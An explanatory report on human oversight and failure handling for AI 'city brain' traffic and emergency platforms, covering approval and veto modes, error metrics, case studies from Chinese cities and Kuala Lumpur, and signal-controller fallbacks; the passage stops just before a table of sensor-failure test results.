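# Oversight and Failure Handling for AI in City-Brain Control Systems

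## What city brains do and where people can intervene

A city brain is a municipal platform that combines data from many agencies and uses AI to advise on or control city operations. The data may come from traffic cameras, road sensors, navigation apps, flood gauges and residents' calls to the city. Cities most often use these platforms to manage traffic, but they have also used them to respond to emergencies and detect street incidents such as crashes, floods or crowds.

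The idea comes from Hangzhou, the eastern Chinese city where the technology company Alibaba is based. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud computing business, proposed it in 2016 as a remedy for traffic jams. That October, Alibaba Cloud (2016) announced that the Hangzhou government was leading the project with 13 firms, and that a pilot in the city's Xiaoshan district had raised traffic speeds by 11%. The Chongqing newspaper 重庆日报 (2020) later reported an average gain of 3% to 5% and a maximum of 11%.

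A city brain links sensor data to action. Wang, who invented it, told a conference in 2016 that a surveillance camera and a traffic light sat on the same pole but exchanged no data. The camera recorded the queue while the light ran through its preset programme. In the remarks that Alibaba Cloud published, he called this the longest distance in the world. In *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025*, a report for the UN's human settlements agency, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) ask every city official what the "traffic light" in their department is and where their "camera" is. Wang is promoting his own invention, but the question is also useful for oversight. Anyone who wants to supervise a city brain needs to know where a person can still intervene between the sensor and the action, and for how long.

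The platforms have since spread across China and gained more functions. *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025) describes how the city's third version added the language model DeepSeek-R1 and virtual assistants that help residents with paperwork. Hong Kong is only starting, as its chief executive announced an "AI City Brain" in September 2026. *建設AI城市大腦提升治理* (2026), from Hong Kong's Information Services Department, describes a platform that will send departments AI risk warnings about extreme weather, major events and day-to-day public order.

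### One crash, step by step

Engineers use the term "control loop" for the repeated cycle of sensing, analysing, deciding and acting. The paper *City brain*, a technical account of the platform and its use in several Chinese cities, describes much the same sequence, from "cognition" through optimisation and decision-making to "intervention".

Suppose two cars collide on a weekday morning and block one lane of a main road, a few hundred metres past a junction. One driver needs an ambulance. A roadside camera streams video to a data centre, where software extracts measurements such as traffic speed and queue length and compares them with speeds from drivers' phones. The software raises a score when vehicles stand still in a live lane. Once the score passes a threshold, the software treats the event as an incident and alerts the traffic desk.

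A junction's traffic lights repeat a cycle, typically of one to two minutes, and each group of permitted movements gets a share of the green time. After the crash, the software can shorten the green for traffic heading into the blocked lane and lengthen it for traffic on the detour. The Shanghai news site SHINE described plans in Hangzhou for a system that could also rearrange lanes and prohibit left or right turns. *Urban Traffic Control Meets Decision Recommendation System* (Ji, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes the older method, in which signal engineers intervene by hand at individual junctions, as laborious and unworkable across a large network.

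Meanwhile, someone has phoned for help. Computer-aided dispatch, the software that logs emergency calls, tracks vehicles and recommends or assigns them, recommends an ambulance to the dispatcher. The city brain can then turn traffic lights green ahead of the ambulance. China Daily's *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (2018) reported a field test in which an ambulance got through 21 traffic lights in about 14 minutes, on a trip that would otherwise have taken nearly half an hour. Finally, the platform stores a record of the event.

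What a person can do about any of this depends on the step.

| Step | What a person can see | What they can change | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | The live picture, if this camera is on someone's screen | The angle, or the choice of camera | The feed, at the cost of every later step that relies on it |
| Detection | Usually nothing, because the score stays inside the software | The threshold, in advance and for all events | Detection as a whole, seldom a single result |
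| Alert | The place, the time and perhaps a video clip | The type of incident, its location or its urgency | The alert, by dismissing it |
| Signal change | The plan now running and the one the AI has chosen | The green times, or the choice of plan | The new plan, before or after it starts |
| Dispatch | The call, the available vehicles and the recommended one | The vehicle or its route | The assignment, until the vehicle arrives |
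| Record | The log and the stored video | What the platform will log next time | Nothing about this crash |

People usually make the choices with the widest effect early, and rarely during an incident. An engineer who raises the detection threshold in March determines which crashes will trigger alerts at the traffic desk in June. The operator at that desk has more visible control, but only over one alert at a time, and can't act on a crash that never triggered one.

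The steps also depend on each other. If a dispatcher swaps one ambulance for another, the green lights need to follow the new one, and a traffic operator who cancels an odd-looking run of greens may unknowingly delay an ambulance. The log has to include the AI's proposal and the name of whoever accepted it, as well as the final signal plan. Otherwise, nobody can establish later whether a person or the software made the choice.

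### Approval, veto and autonomous mode

In approval mode, the AI recommends an action and nothing happens until a person agrees. Hong Kong has promised to work this way. Its secretary for security said that the AI would only assist with analysis and that people would have to check that every recommendation was reasonable and workable, as 陳 (2026) reported in *「AI城市大腦」系統建議須經人手驗證*. The system is still unfinished. *AI城市大腦首階段料2028年完成* (Hong Kong's Information Services Department, 2026) reports that the chief secretary, the city's most senior official after the chief executive, expected the first stage to be completed in early 2028 and the whole platform to take six to nine years to mature. The first stage will give priority to connecting existing AI systems for landslide warnings and flood monitoring. Even if staff check every warning carefully, the approval step won't catch a flood that the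 AI missed, because there will be no warning to check.

In veto mode the AI acts unless a person stops it in time. If the software recalculates its signal plan every cycle, an operator has only a minute or two to notice the plan, understand it and object, possibly for hundreds of junctions at once. With one operator on shift at three in the morning, a system in veto mode is effectively autonomous.

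In autonomous mode, the AI acts without case-by-case review, and people monitor its overall performance. As Alibaba Cloud describes it, the Xiaoshan pilot comes closest to this mode, with traffic lights that adjusted in real time and green phases that lengthened automatically.

*Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities* (Mushkani, 2025) sets out a similar ladder for more general city AI that does not exist yet. On the lowest rung, the AI is a "tool" that only supplies performance figures. An "assistant" proposes options and a human selects one; an "associate" carries out routine tasks while a human intervenes on exceptions; and a "pioneer" explores new policies while humans review the strategic results. The "assistant" resembles approval mode. The "associate" resembles veto mode, but the paper leaves open whether the human can step in before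 an action takes effect or only afterwards, a distinction that is essential to veto mode. Mushkani recommends that cities start on the lower rungs and climb gradually. This is sensible advice, but the position paper supports it with argument rather than a trial in a working city.

One platform can use all three modes within the same minute. After the crash, the dispatcher approves the ambulance. The detour plan starts in sixty seconds unless the traffic desk cancels it. Three junctions away, the platform extends a green light by four seconds without human review. A city that says its platform has "a human in the loop" therefore tells residents very little unless it also says which actions a person controls and how long that person has to act.

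### Supervision, audit and override

Supervision means that someone watches the system while it operates and responds to what it does. An audit is a check by someone other than the operator, using records or tests, and can happen months later. In an override, a person stops, changes or replaces the AI's decision.

A city can have any one of these without the others. Control-room staff may watch a signal plan without having the authority to change it. An auditor may prove that half the alerts in a district were false but have no power over future alerts. A police officer who switches a junction to manual control overrides the AI, but may never have seen its screens.

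Hong Kong's arrangements show how easily supervision can be confused with audit. The working group for its city brain, chaired by the chief secretary, first met on 4 December 2026. Hong Kong's Information Services Department's *AI城市大腦系統工作組首次開會* (2026) lists the group's duties as guiding the strategy, following the design and construction, coordinating departments, monitoring the running system, and continually reviewing and improving its results. This is senior-level supervision, but the group's reviews cannot count as audits because the group is also responsible for getting the system built. An audit would have to come from outside the group, for example from the city's Audit Commission.

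Mushkani includes the frequency of successful overrides by citizens among the indicators a city might track. On its own, this number is hard to interpret as a measure of human control. Few overrides may mean that the AI is nearly always right, that people do not notice its mistakes, or that the override button is hard to find.

### What it takes to switch the AI off

A demand that officials be able to "switch it off" sounds the same for every function. In practice it asks for quite different things.

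A junction cannot do without signals, so the lights need another timing plan the moment the AI stops. This is usually a simpler plan that the roadside equipment can run by itself. It is an example of a fallback state, a simpler way of running the service that is tested in advance and takes over when the AI is stopped or fails.

Emergency calls keep arriving when the software fails, so dispatchers need another way to assign vehicles. They can use a map, a radio and written notes if they know where each ambulance is and which calls are still waiting. If only the failed system held that information, they first have to radio every crew to ask. Dispatchers also have to practise the manual procedure, because they can't rely on it if nobody on the shift has ever used it.

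An incident flag is easy to override because an operator can ignore it without changing anything in the street. But operators can rely on this option only while the city keeps its older sources of information, such as patrols, phone calls and staff watching the cameras. If the city has cut those because the flags seemed good enough, ignoring the flags leaves the control room with less information than it had before the AI was introduced.

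A shared platform makes intervention harder. Wang and colleagues present coordination across departments as the purpose of a city brain, and describe how Hangzhou added a "central system" in 2018 to achieve it. But when departments share data, shutting down video analysis because of a privacy complaint, for example, may also deprive traffic signals of queue lengths and dispatchers of crash locations. Officials need to know what else will stop working before they shut a system down.

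### Measuring errors

Whether to switch the AI off depends partly on how often it is wrong, which can be measured in several ways for a system that flags incidents. Let $TP$ (true positives) be the number of real incidents the system flags and $FN$ (false negatives) the number it misses. Let $FP$ (false positives) be the number of flags raised when there was no incident, and $TN$ (true negatives) the number of cases without an incident that the system does not flag.

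Sensitivity is the share of real incidents that the system flags:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

The false-positive rate is the share of uneventful cases that the system flags by mistake:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real incidents:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

Lowering the detection threshold catches more real crashes but raises more false alarms, so a supplier can improve sensitivity at will if nobody checks precision or the false-positive rate. Operators learn roughly how precise a system is by working through its alerts. They cannot judge sensitivity this way because missed incidents do not appear on the screen; someone has to find them through another source, such as emergency calls, and compare. The false-positive rate is the easiest to misread because it depends on what counts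 as one uneventful case (a camera-hour, a minute or a single frame of video), and because a system with a very low rate can still have poor precision where incidents are rare.

### Four kinds of failure

These rates cover only some of the possible failures. Four types of failure need separate treatment because a remedy for one may not fix another.

The AI may produce a wrong output, such as reporting the crash on the wrong carriageway or lengthening the green light that feeds the blocked lane. Most people who ask for an override have this kind of failure in mind, and an override does help if someone notices the error in time.

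The system may produce no output if the camera link drops or the crash happens at an angle that the software handles badly. The traffic desk then receives nothing, so operators have no decision to override. On their screens, a failed feed can look exactly like a quiet road unless the platform reports the health of its own sensors and people have another way to hear about the crash.

Sometimes the system's output is correct but nobody acts on it. An alert with the right location may arrive during a shift change, or go to an official who has no authority to close the road. Both cases would pass a test of the software alone. The fault lies in staffing, procedure or the division of powers, so a more accurate model would not fix it.

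Finally, the system may work as designed towards a bad objective. In 2021 an international contest, the City Brain Challenge, asked 1,156 teams to control the signals at 2,048 simulated junctions, using data from Nanchang, China. *CBLab* (2022) describes the teams' goals as serving more vehicles and reducing traffic delay. These goals are reasonable for a contest, but they leave out pedestrians. On a real street, a controller could improve both figures by making people wait longer to cross. An operator who judged each signal change by the flow of cars would think it was correct.

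The founding idea of city brains has the same difficulty. Wang's "City Brain Question" asks whether a city could manage on 10% of the resources it now uses. Emergency services deliberately keep some ambulances idle so that one is free for the next call, but by that standard an idle ambulance is waste. Wang does not propose to cut them. But software set to minimise idle vehicles would do so without malfunctioning, and an operator watching one dispatch at a time would be unlikely to notice. Finding this kind of failure requires someone who reviews results over months and has the authority to question the objective.

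## Case studies of city brains in operation

The top level of Hangzhou's city government has the authority to change the city brain's objective. The most detailed outside account is *Urban management in authoritarian China*, a chapter by Tsai, Lin and Wang in Tsai's 2026 book from the Australian National University's press. Between June 2020 and May 2022, the three researchers interviewed ten grassroots cadres (junior officials who carry out policy) and three scholars from official institutions. Many interviewees avoided the subject of social control, and some spoke openly only after they came to trust the researchers. Tsai and colleagues do not claim their findings hold for other Chinese cities.

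### Who runs Hangzhou's platform

The city's party secretary or mayor heads a leading group of department and district chiefs that directs the platform. Under this group, a big data bureau (the Data Resources Administration in Hangzhou) collects raw data from departments and builds a shared database. The platform analyses the data with programs that outside companies write and maintain. "Special teams" drawn from several departments then act on the results. The police lead the traffic team, which also has members from the transport and health departments.

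Departments hand over their data partly because their officials' careers depend on it. Hangzhou ranks 101 departments and localities by the data they upload, and the figures count in officials' annual appraisals. According to Tsai and colleagues, the mayor severely criticises the head of any unit that uploads too little, and that person's chances of promotion suffer. As they describe it, the ranking rewards quantity, so a department could get the same credit for readings from a broken sensor as for accurate ones.

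Departments also shape the platform's objectives. A command centre employee told Tsai and colleagues that programmers can't write a suitable program until a department knows which problem it wants to solve. Hangzhou's transport department wanted less rush-hour congestion, so the programmers calculated traffic flow and speed on main roads at peak times. If a department leaves pedestrians out of its request, they will also be missing from what operators later see on their screens.

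### Which alerts officials act on

Tsai and colleagues argue that appraisals also influence how officials use the platform. Social stability is a "hard target" in the annual appraisal, so officials give most attention to policing and disease control, and less to welfare, school attendance and jobs. As evidence, they note that policing and health have their own teams, while a single "comprehensive" team handles most everyday services. Road crashes are a high priority because relatives may protest outside the police bureau if an ambulance is late or the family gets no compensation.

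If this is right, how likely officials are to respond to an alert depends on the consequences they would face for ignoring it, and a more accurate model would change little. The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Tsai and colleagues did not count alerts or compare how quickly officials responded to different kinds. By their own account, Hangzhou also has special teams for tourism and environmental protection, which have little to do with public order.

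They also describe an alert for more than 350 older people who live alone. When someone's electricity use drops sharply, the platform sends social workers a request to visit. The authors suggest that officials may have unrest in mind here too, because a death through neglect could lead to protests. If concern about unrest can explain both what officials attend to and what they neglect, the theory is hard to disprove. A log of alerts and response times, sorted by type, would test it much better than interviews.

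Pressure from above can also lead officials to misuse an override. During the pandemic, Chinese cities gave residents a health code that showed their risk of infection. When a bank in Zhengzhou ran into trouble in June 2022, officials who feared a rush of withdrawals turned its customers' codes red, which meant they had to stay at home. The abuse set off mass protests. The system was under human control, since officials had changed its result themselves. An audit therefore needs to cover what people change as well as what the AI decides.

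### What the AI controls and who can intervene

Li reported in *Free Flowing* (2019) that by late 2019 Hangzhou's platform controlled half of the traffic lights at the city's expressway entrances and adjusted itself every two minutes. Tsai and colleagues describe a similarly automatic response to crashes. Traffic police once had to attend every accident to work out who was at fault, but now cameras record the vehicles' registrations, and the platform can call out police and emergency services within 20 seconds. Neither Li nor Tsai and colleagues mention anyone who approves these actions or can cancel them, so both processes appear to run in autonomous mode.

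The signals in Tongzhou, Beijing's "subcentre", also run in autonomous mode. U4SSC's *Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People's Republic of)* (2026), a case study from a UN initiative on smart cities, describes three strategies for different times of day. In quiet periods, each junction adjusts its own timing to the traffic that cameras detect. As traffic builds up or dies down, the system links junctions into short "green waves", so that a driver who has stopped once can pass through the next three or four. At peak times, it adjusts all the lights in the region together and diverts traffic at the region's edge.

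The case study mentions no operator or override, although it acknowledges that the system could respond more flexibly to "special situations". A summary accompanying the U4SSC study refers to a continuing need for human oversight but does not say who should provide it. This gap matters because an operator would be most useful in unusual situations.

A wider police project in Beijing covers 1,148 junctions and includes a control centre in Tongzhou, though the UN study does not make clear how far the two systems overlap. Beijing Traffic Management Bureau's *1700处智能交通综合信号控制系统项目绩效评价报告* (2024), an accounting firm's evaluation of the project, describes tests on 64 main roads. Software chooses a signal plan according to how full the road is, then adjusts the cycle length, the split of green time and the delay between one junction's green and the next. On a single road it made more than 700 adjustments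 in a day, or about one every two minutes, which is too many for anyone to sensibly approve each one.

Beijing's traffic police have broader commands on their control platform, including a "one-click escort" function and special modules for a marathon, stadium events and the annual session of parliament. Most of these are for events that the police know about months ahead, although the evaluation presents them as a way to respond quickly to unexpected incidents. It does not record how often officers use them or how long ordinary traffic takes to recover.

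Shanghai's police began piloting a "traffic congestion management model" in March 2025 and were running it at 360 junctions by the end of that year. According to Yang (2026), who reported on a January police briefing, the model detects hold-ups and generates signal plans. New plans used to take one or two weeks to reach the street, but the model issues them in real time. The slower process gave engineers time to spot mistakes, and Yang mentions no approval step in the new one. The police planned to extend the model to more than 1,800 junctions by the end of October 2026.

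Shanghai's wider traffic information system leaves more decisions to people. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025) describes a system that monitors 33,000 junctions, can test measures in simulation beforehand, and sends police more than 50 alerts a day about traffic anomalies. Officers decide how to respond to each alert, as in approval mode, and there are few enough alerts for a police force to check.

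Xinmin Weekly (2020) reported that Pudong, a large district of Shanghai, had 3,644 junctions with signals, up from 74 in 1993. Before the new model arrived, two police officers and two other staff were enough to cover the signals at all its key points. The report does not give the number of key points, but even if they made up only a tenth of the junctions, each person would have had about 90 to watch. At that ratio, most changes in veto mode would take effect without anyone seeing them.

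In Kuala Lumpur, it is harder even to establish which system is running. Business Today's *MDEC and Alibaba Gives the City a 'Brain'* (2018) announced a "Malaysia City Brain" that would start with 382 camera feeds and 281 junctions, with a pilot phase due to end that May. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, carried a report of plans to connect it to emergency dispatch and ambulance calls. The Star's *Kuala Lumpur set to become smart city next year* (2019) still called it a pilot.

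Since then City Hall has turned to a local supplier. Keran (2025), in *ITMAX, DBKL Sign RM42 Million Smart Traffic Light System Deal*, reports that the Malaysian firm ITMAX won a three-year contract to operate and maintain smart traffic lights, after being appointed in 2023 to install controllers of its own design. Keran does not mention Alibaba. The current system detects crashes and illegal parking from camera feeds and adjusts signals at critical junctions, according to a ministry statement, Smart City Expo Kuala Lumpur's *Kuala Lumpur on Track to Becoming an AI-Driven City* (2025). City Hall has a command centre, but neither source specifies whether its operators can override the signals themselves or must ask the contractor. Having to ask could delay the response to a crash blocking a junction by several minutes.

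### Language models and agents

Hangzhou's language model helps residents with paperwork, while Shanghai's police use a similar kind of system much closer to traffic-signal control. They call it a "large model", the usual Chinese term for language models and related systems. According to Yang, the police first trained it on the basics of traffic management, then on more than 950,000 items about roads, signals, markings and the causes of congestion. Experienced officers and engineers corrected it over 48 rounds of tuning.

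Early on, the model mistook cars yielding to pedestrians for a traffic jam. The police retrained it on more than 6,000 typical examples of vehicles held up at junctions, and the accuracy of its alerts rose from 84.4% to 96.7%. The error matters because a controller that treats yielding to pedestrians as congestion could discourage drivers from doing it.

The model can also generate explanations. At a junction near Changhai Hospital, its output attributed a queue on the road to the hospital's full car park. The queue overloaded some lanes, while the north–south light was often green with no cars to use it. The output recommended a tidal lane, which changes direction with demand. An engineer can check an explanation like this against the street much more easily than a list of green times. But a convincing diagnosis doesn't prove that the signal plan is safe, and if the plan takes effect immediately,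 engineers have no time to check either one first.

Other Chinese systems are at an earlier stage, or less has been published about their use. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai launches its first AI model for urban traffic* (2025) introduces Tongda, a language model from a state-owned company that answers specialist questions and serves as the "central brain" of management platforms. The city is also seeking a large model for its transport command centre that will generate emergency plans and call them up automatically, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's tender, *上海交通运行和应急指挥系统(2026年升级改造)项目工程建设采购需求*. Unlike a plan that officials have written and rehearsed, one that a model writes during an emergency is a fallback only if somebody has time to read it.

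AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps, are also entering the field. In February 2026 the Jiangsu Internet Association, a provincial industry body, published *高快速路交通管控智能体系统应用指南*, a guide to using them to control traffic on highways and urban expressways. Like a tender, the guide is evidence of what officials and suppliers want, but it doesn't show that an agent is running a road today.

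Some buyers see human involvement as a problem. In the Shanghai Public Security Bureau's *用户需求书* (user requirements document) for a 2026 upgrade, the traffic police expect automatic detection of violations to reduce interference from "human factors" and make enforcement fairer. This hope is reasonable where officers have shown favouritism, but it also makes the buyer less likely to ask for an easy way to overrule the software.

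### Testing the performance figures

A good test of a signal system needs a control group, meaning similar roads without the AI over the same months. None of the main claims is backed by such a comparison. Without one, traffic improvements caused by a school holiday, a new metro line or the end of roadworks can be wrongly credited to the software.

| Place | Claimed improvement | Who supplied the figure | Baseline |
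|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, expressway entrances | Traffic flow up 15.3% | Li, without naming who measured it | Not given |
| Tongzhou | Speed up 15.6%, travel time on main roads down 32.5% | U4SSC, from internet and traffic-management data | Before the new timings, no dates |
| Beijing, Xueyuan Road | Speed up 9.1% | The accounting firm's evaluation of the police project | Not given |
| Shanghai, 360 junctions | Speed up 12.9% | The police, from a third party's navigation data | Earlier average of 21.87 km/h, no dates |

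The two Tongzhou figures cannot describe the same trips. Travel time is distance divided by speed, so a 15.6% rise in speed over a fixed route shortens the journey by

$$1-\frac{1}{1.156}\approx 13.5\%.$$

To cut the time by 32.5%, cars would have to go about 48% faster. The speed figure is for vehicles "within the city" and the time figure is for main urban roads, so both may be correct for different sets of roads, but then neither can be used to confirm the other. The system's peak-time strategy raises a further doubt, because if it keeps traffic out of the centre by diverting it at the edge, speeds in the centre will rise while some drivers have longer journeys.

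The case study is not independent either. A university researcher from Beijing and officials from the city's data centre and urban management command centre helped lead the work, and its reference list consists of two government home pages. This is common in the field. The city cases in the UN report by Wang and colleagues drew on contributions from agencies including Hangzhou's data bureau and Chengdu's traffic police.

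Shanghai's headline figure is more transparent because Yang gives the speeds behind it. Speeds rose from 21.87 to 24.53 km/h, an increase of 12.2%, slightly less than the reported 12.9%. The difference may arise because the police averaged the percentages for individual junctions. A bigger problem is that they started with important and congested junctions. Junctions chosen when their congestion is temporarily at its worst will tend to improve whatever the city does.

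Other results from Shanghai are more convincing. In a group of 20 junctions in the Kongjiang area, average speed rose by 13.2% while traffic volume rose by 14.9%, so lighter traffic cannot explain the increase in speed. Near Changhai Hospital, speed rose by about half, also with more traffic. The tidal lane there may explain most of that increase, however, and it would have worked equally well if an engineer had thought of it. The AI's diagnosis was useful, but the result is little help in deciding whether a city should let the software change signals without approval.

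Kuala Lumpur's figures are larger and even harder to attribute to AI. Guo and Leong (2025), in *Kuala Lumpur Smart Mobility*, report that the average commute fell from 35 to 27 minutes and emergency response times from 18 to 11 minutes. They took the numbers from government reports and technical notes, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They also credit the improvements jointly to the city brain, an older traffic information system and a tunnel that carries both cars and floodwater, so even accurate figures would not show what the AI contributed.

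The baseline for Hangzhou's ambulance claim has changed. Business Today reported that ambulances in the Xiaoshan district had halved their average time to a destination, compared with their own past performance. Li instead says that ambulances anywhere in the city can get a patient to hospital in half the time the authorities require, a limit they may have been beating for years. Guo and Leong (2025), in *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou*, also find that response times fell markedly and that traffic improved in the pilot corridors. A city and its supplier try hardest in pilot corridors, so results there are a poor guide to the rest of the network.

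The meaning of another figure, 150,000 police officers, has changed even more between sources. Tsai and colleagues write that Hangzhou needed 150,000 traffic police on duty every day before it had the city brain. In Li's article, an Alibaba Cloud executive uses the same number for the officers it would take to watch all the city's video around the clock. The executive's version is far more likely, because 150,000 traffic police in a city of nine or ten million people would mean one on duty for every 60 to 70 residents. The difference matters for oversight. If the platform had replaced 150,000 officers, the city could bring some of them back to check its work, but there was no human check to restore if nobody ever watched most of the video.

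Li also notes that Hangzhou dropped from fifth to 57th among China's most congested cities between 2016 and 2018. A ranking of many cities is harder to cherry-pick than a figure from a single junction. But a city's rank can also fall because traffic elsewhere gets worse, and the ranking does not isolate the platform's effect from other changes in Hangzhou over those two years.

The most formal assessment of any of these systems is an accounting firm's evaluation of the Beijing project, for which the city had approved a budget of 937 million yuan. The firm gave the project 89.38 points out of 100, just short of the top grade. It awarded 25.2 of the 30 points available for benefits, even though it found too little comparative data on accidents, traffic efficiency and congestion. As evidence of safety benefits, it cited the 16.5 million violations that the new cameras had recorded, but that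 figure measures camera activity rather than injuries. Two police units reported being satisfied, but nobody surveyed the public.

The evaluation was also quick and not very independent. The firm began in late April 2024, coached the project's managers in writing their own performance report, held one meeting of experts and delivered its evaluation by 20 May. Still, the firm recorded that the data were missing and told the police to start collecting them, which went further than the other case studies.

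### Overrides and missed events

None of the studies from the four cities gives an override rate. To calculate one, a city would have to record each AI decision that a person had the chance to change, whether the person looked at it, what they did and how it turned out. Beijing's software evidently counts its own adjustments, since the evaluation cites 700 a day on one road, but the evaluation doesn't report how often officers reversed them.

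The reported accuracy figures also leave out events that the software missed. Business Today reported that Hangzhou's platform flagged more than 500 violations, jams and accidents a day with 92% accuracy. If "accuracy" here means precision, about 40 of those reports were wrong each day. Shanghai's 96.7% likewise covers only alerts that the model raised, so neither figure would change if the software missed half of all crashes.

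Shanghai's police could probably already compare alerts with reported crashes, because their system combines accident records, violations and police reports, but this may get harder over time. On roads that police drones patrol, calls to the 110 emergency number fell by 11.3% in a year, which the city presents as a success. There may have been fewer incidents, or drivers may have stopped calling because they expect a drone to come. If drivers have stopped calling, the police are losing an independent record that would show what the drones and cameras miss.

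The findings of a case study also depend on when it is written. A study of Zhengzhou in a dry year would not have uncovered the monitoring weaknesses that the July 2021 flood exposed. Routine logs would be more useful than another study of a month when the system worked well, and Shanghai may soon have some. The tender for its transport command centre also specifies a function that traces how staff handled each incident. If the log keeps the AI's original proposal alongside the final decision, the city will be able to calculate how often people overrule the AI.

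## Engineering tests of traffic-signal fallbacks and overrides

Cities that run a city brain publish little about how their traffic lights behave when the AI fails. Engineers can find out by disabling sensors or blocking commands, nearly always in simulation. These tests help show whether a junction stays safe after someone switches the AI off, and whether traffic then moves better or worse.

### The layers of a signal system

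Several layers of equipment and software control a junction. The lower layers are simple and sit in a roadside cabinet. A city brain's AI is the top layer and usually runs in a data centre.

The lowest layer is the conflict monitor, separate hardware that forces a safe display, usually a flashing light, if conflicting greens appear. MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from the Kansas City region's planning council, describes it as protection against a faulty controller. After a malfunction, the Texas transport department (TxDOT) manual *Flashing Operation* recommends flashing red in every direction, which American drivers treat as a stop sign. The Florida equivalent, FDOT's *Chapter 3 Signals*, allows the monitor or a manual switch to start the flashing at any moment.

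The US federal rules are in the Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices for Streets and Highways*, last revised in March 2026. The manual's chapter *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* requires every signal to have an independent flasher and a manual switch to start it. The lights must keep flashing even if someone removes the controller or the conflict monitor from the cabinet. The agency's *Traffic Signal Program Handbook* (Balke, Sunkari and colleagues, 2023), written for signal managers, also lists the controller, monitor and flasher as separate parts.

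This protection has limits. Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base* (2021), a county help page, warns that a crash or strong wind can twist a signal head so that its green light faces the wrong street. The page also says that a junction keeps flashing until a technician repairs it, so a fault at many junctions at once could tie up a whole maintenance team. A conflict monitor also doesn't check whether the timing is sensible, so a green light can serve an empty road for ten minutes without triggering it.

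The next layer up is the local controller, the roadside computer that changes the lights. It enforces a minimum green, the yellow and all-red intervals between greens, and a pedestrian clearance time, which lets someone who has just stepped off the kerb reach the other side. A person walking at one metre a second needs 15 seconds to cross a 15-metre road, so if the AI requests a change five seconds after they set off, the controller should delay the change for another ten seconds.

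The controller also stores timing plans for different times of day. MARC describes a schedule that switches between coordinated plans and running "free", without coordination between junctions. In some areas, staff at a traffic centre can order a different plan after a crash. A city brain's AI usually works in the central optimiser, which is above these functions in the control hierarchy.

| Layer | Normal job | What it does when the layer above fails |
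|---|---|---|
| Conflict monitor and flasher | Check for conflicting greens | Make the junction flash until a technician arrives |
| Local controller | Changes the lights and enforces minimum times | Runs the junction alone, from its own detectors or fixed times |
| Stored timing plans | Set the green times for each part of the day | Take over when central commands stop |
| Central optimiser | Chooses timings for many junctions together | Carries on unsupervised if no operator is watching |

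If the link to the data centre drops at ten past eight on a Monday morning, a well-configured controller waits briefly for a command and then loads its stored plan for weekday mornings. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* that a central failure can disrupt coordination across much of a network. Drivers may notice longer queues, but each junction still gives pedestrians time to cross.

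An optimiser that keeps running but sends bad commands is harder to deal with. Because commands are still arriving, the controller does not load its stored plan, and it rejects only commands that break its timing rules. Somebody has to notice the bad commands that follow those rules and stop them.

The AI should not be able to change the conflict monitor's settings or the controller's minimum times. If it could shorten the pedestrian clearance time, a single error could both cause a dangerous command and remove the protection against it. A faulty software update or an intruder who takes over the central platform could do the same. Engineers can also test a short list of fixed timing rules far more thoroughly than a neural network. If the AI cannot change those rules, an operator who stops it mainly risks delay, not a collision.

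### Max-pressure control

Max-pressure control is an adaptive method that gives green to the movement with the largest gap between its upstream and downstream queues. The upstream queue is the cars waiting to enter the junction, and the downstream queue is the cars already on the road they would join. Al Asif and colleagues trace the idea to a 1992 method for routing data through radio networks, which traffic researchers adapted about twenty years later.

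For cars going from road $l$ to road $m$, the pressure is

$$w(l,m) = x(l,m) - \sum_{p} r(m,p)\,x(m,p),$$

where $x(l,m)$ is the number waiting to make that movement. The sum is the queue at the far end of road $m$, with each onward movement weighted by $r(m,p)$, the share of cars that go on to road $p$. When several movements share a green, the controller multiplies each pressure by the rate at which cars can cross and adds up the results.

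Suppose two streets cross and have equal crossing rates. The first has 12 cars waiting and 4 on the road beyond, so its pressure is $12-4=8$. The second has 9 waiting and none on the road beyond, so its pressure is $9-0=9$. The second street gets the green despite its shorter queue because the road beyond it is empty.

The method's main attraction is a mathematical guarantee. If any way of timing the signals can stop the queues from growing without limit, max-pressure can too. The proof follows $|X(t)|^2$, the sum of the squares of all the queues at time $t$, and shows that

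$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|X(t+1)|^2-|X(t)|^2 \;\middle|\; X(t)\right]\le k-\varepsilon|X(t)|$$

for some positive constants $k$ and $\varepsilon$. Once the queues are long enough for $\varepsilon|X(t)|$ to exceed $k$, the right-hand side is negative and congestion tends to fall. But the proof assumes roads with unlimited room, known turning shares and a separate queue for each movement. It also limits the average total queue and not any one driver's wait, so a lone car on a side street could wait a very long time without contradicting it.

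The proof also assumes accurate queue counts. If the first street's detector sticks at 30, the controller calculates a pressure of $30-4=26$ against 9 and gives the first street the green, even after the 12 real cars have left. Once the road beyond has emptied, the false pressure rises to 30, and the second street gets a green only when 31 cars are waiting there. That takes nearly four minutes if six cars arrive each minute and 22 minutes if one does. If the street has room for only 25 cars, it never gets a green.

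A maximum wait solves this problem. Al Asif and colleagues describe a version that normally gives the green to the group of movements with the highest pressure but limits how long any group waits between greens. With a limit of 90 seconds, the second street gets a green within 90 seconds of its last one, whatever the broken detector reports. In simulation, this version caused less delay than one that always served movements in a fixed order.

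Some fixed-order versions have their own safeguard, which gives every movement a minimum green and divides the rest of the cycle in proportion to pressure. With 60 seconds to divide, the second street should get about 32. The stuck detector cuts that to 15, which is unfair but still lets some cars through. Either safeguard belongs in the local controller, where it will still work if the optimiser is at fault.

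### Tests with missing sensor readings

Most tests involve missing sensor readings rather than stuck ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, simulated traffic in Jinan and Hangzhou and blanked the west-facing sensor, then both the west- and east-facing sensors. A missing reading counts as zero, so the controller treats a full road as an empty one. They also tested recovery software that estimates the missing readings. The table gives average travel times in seconds.

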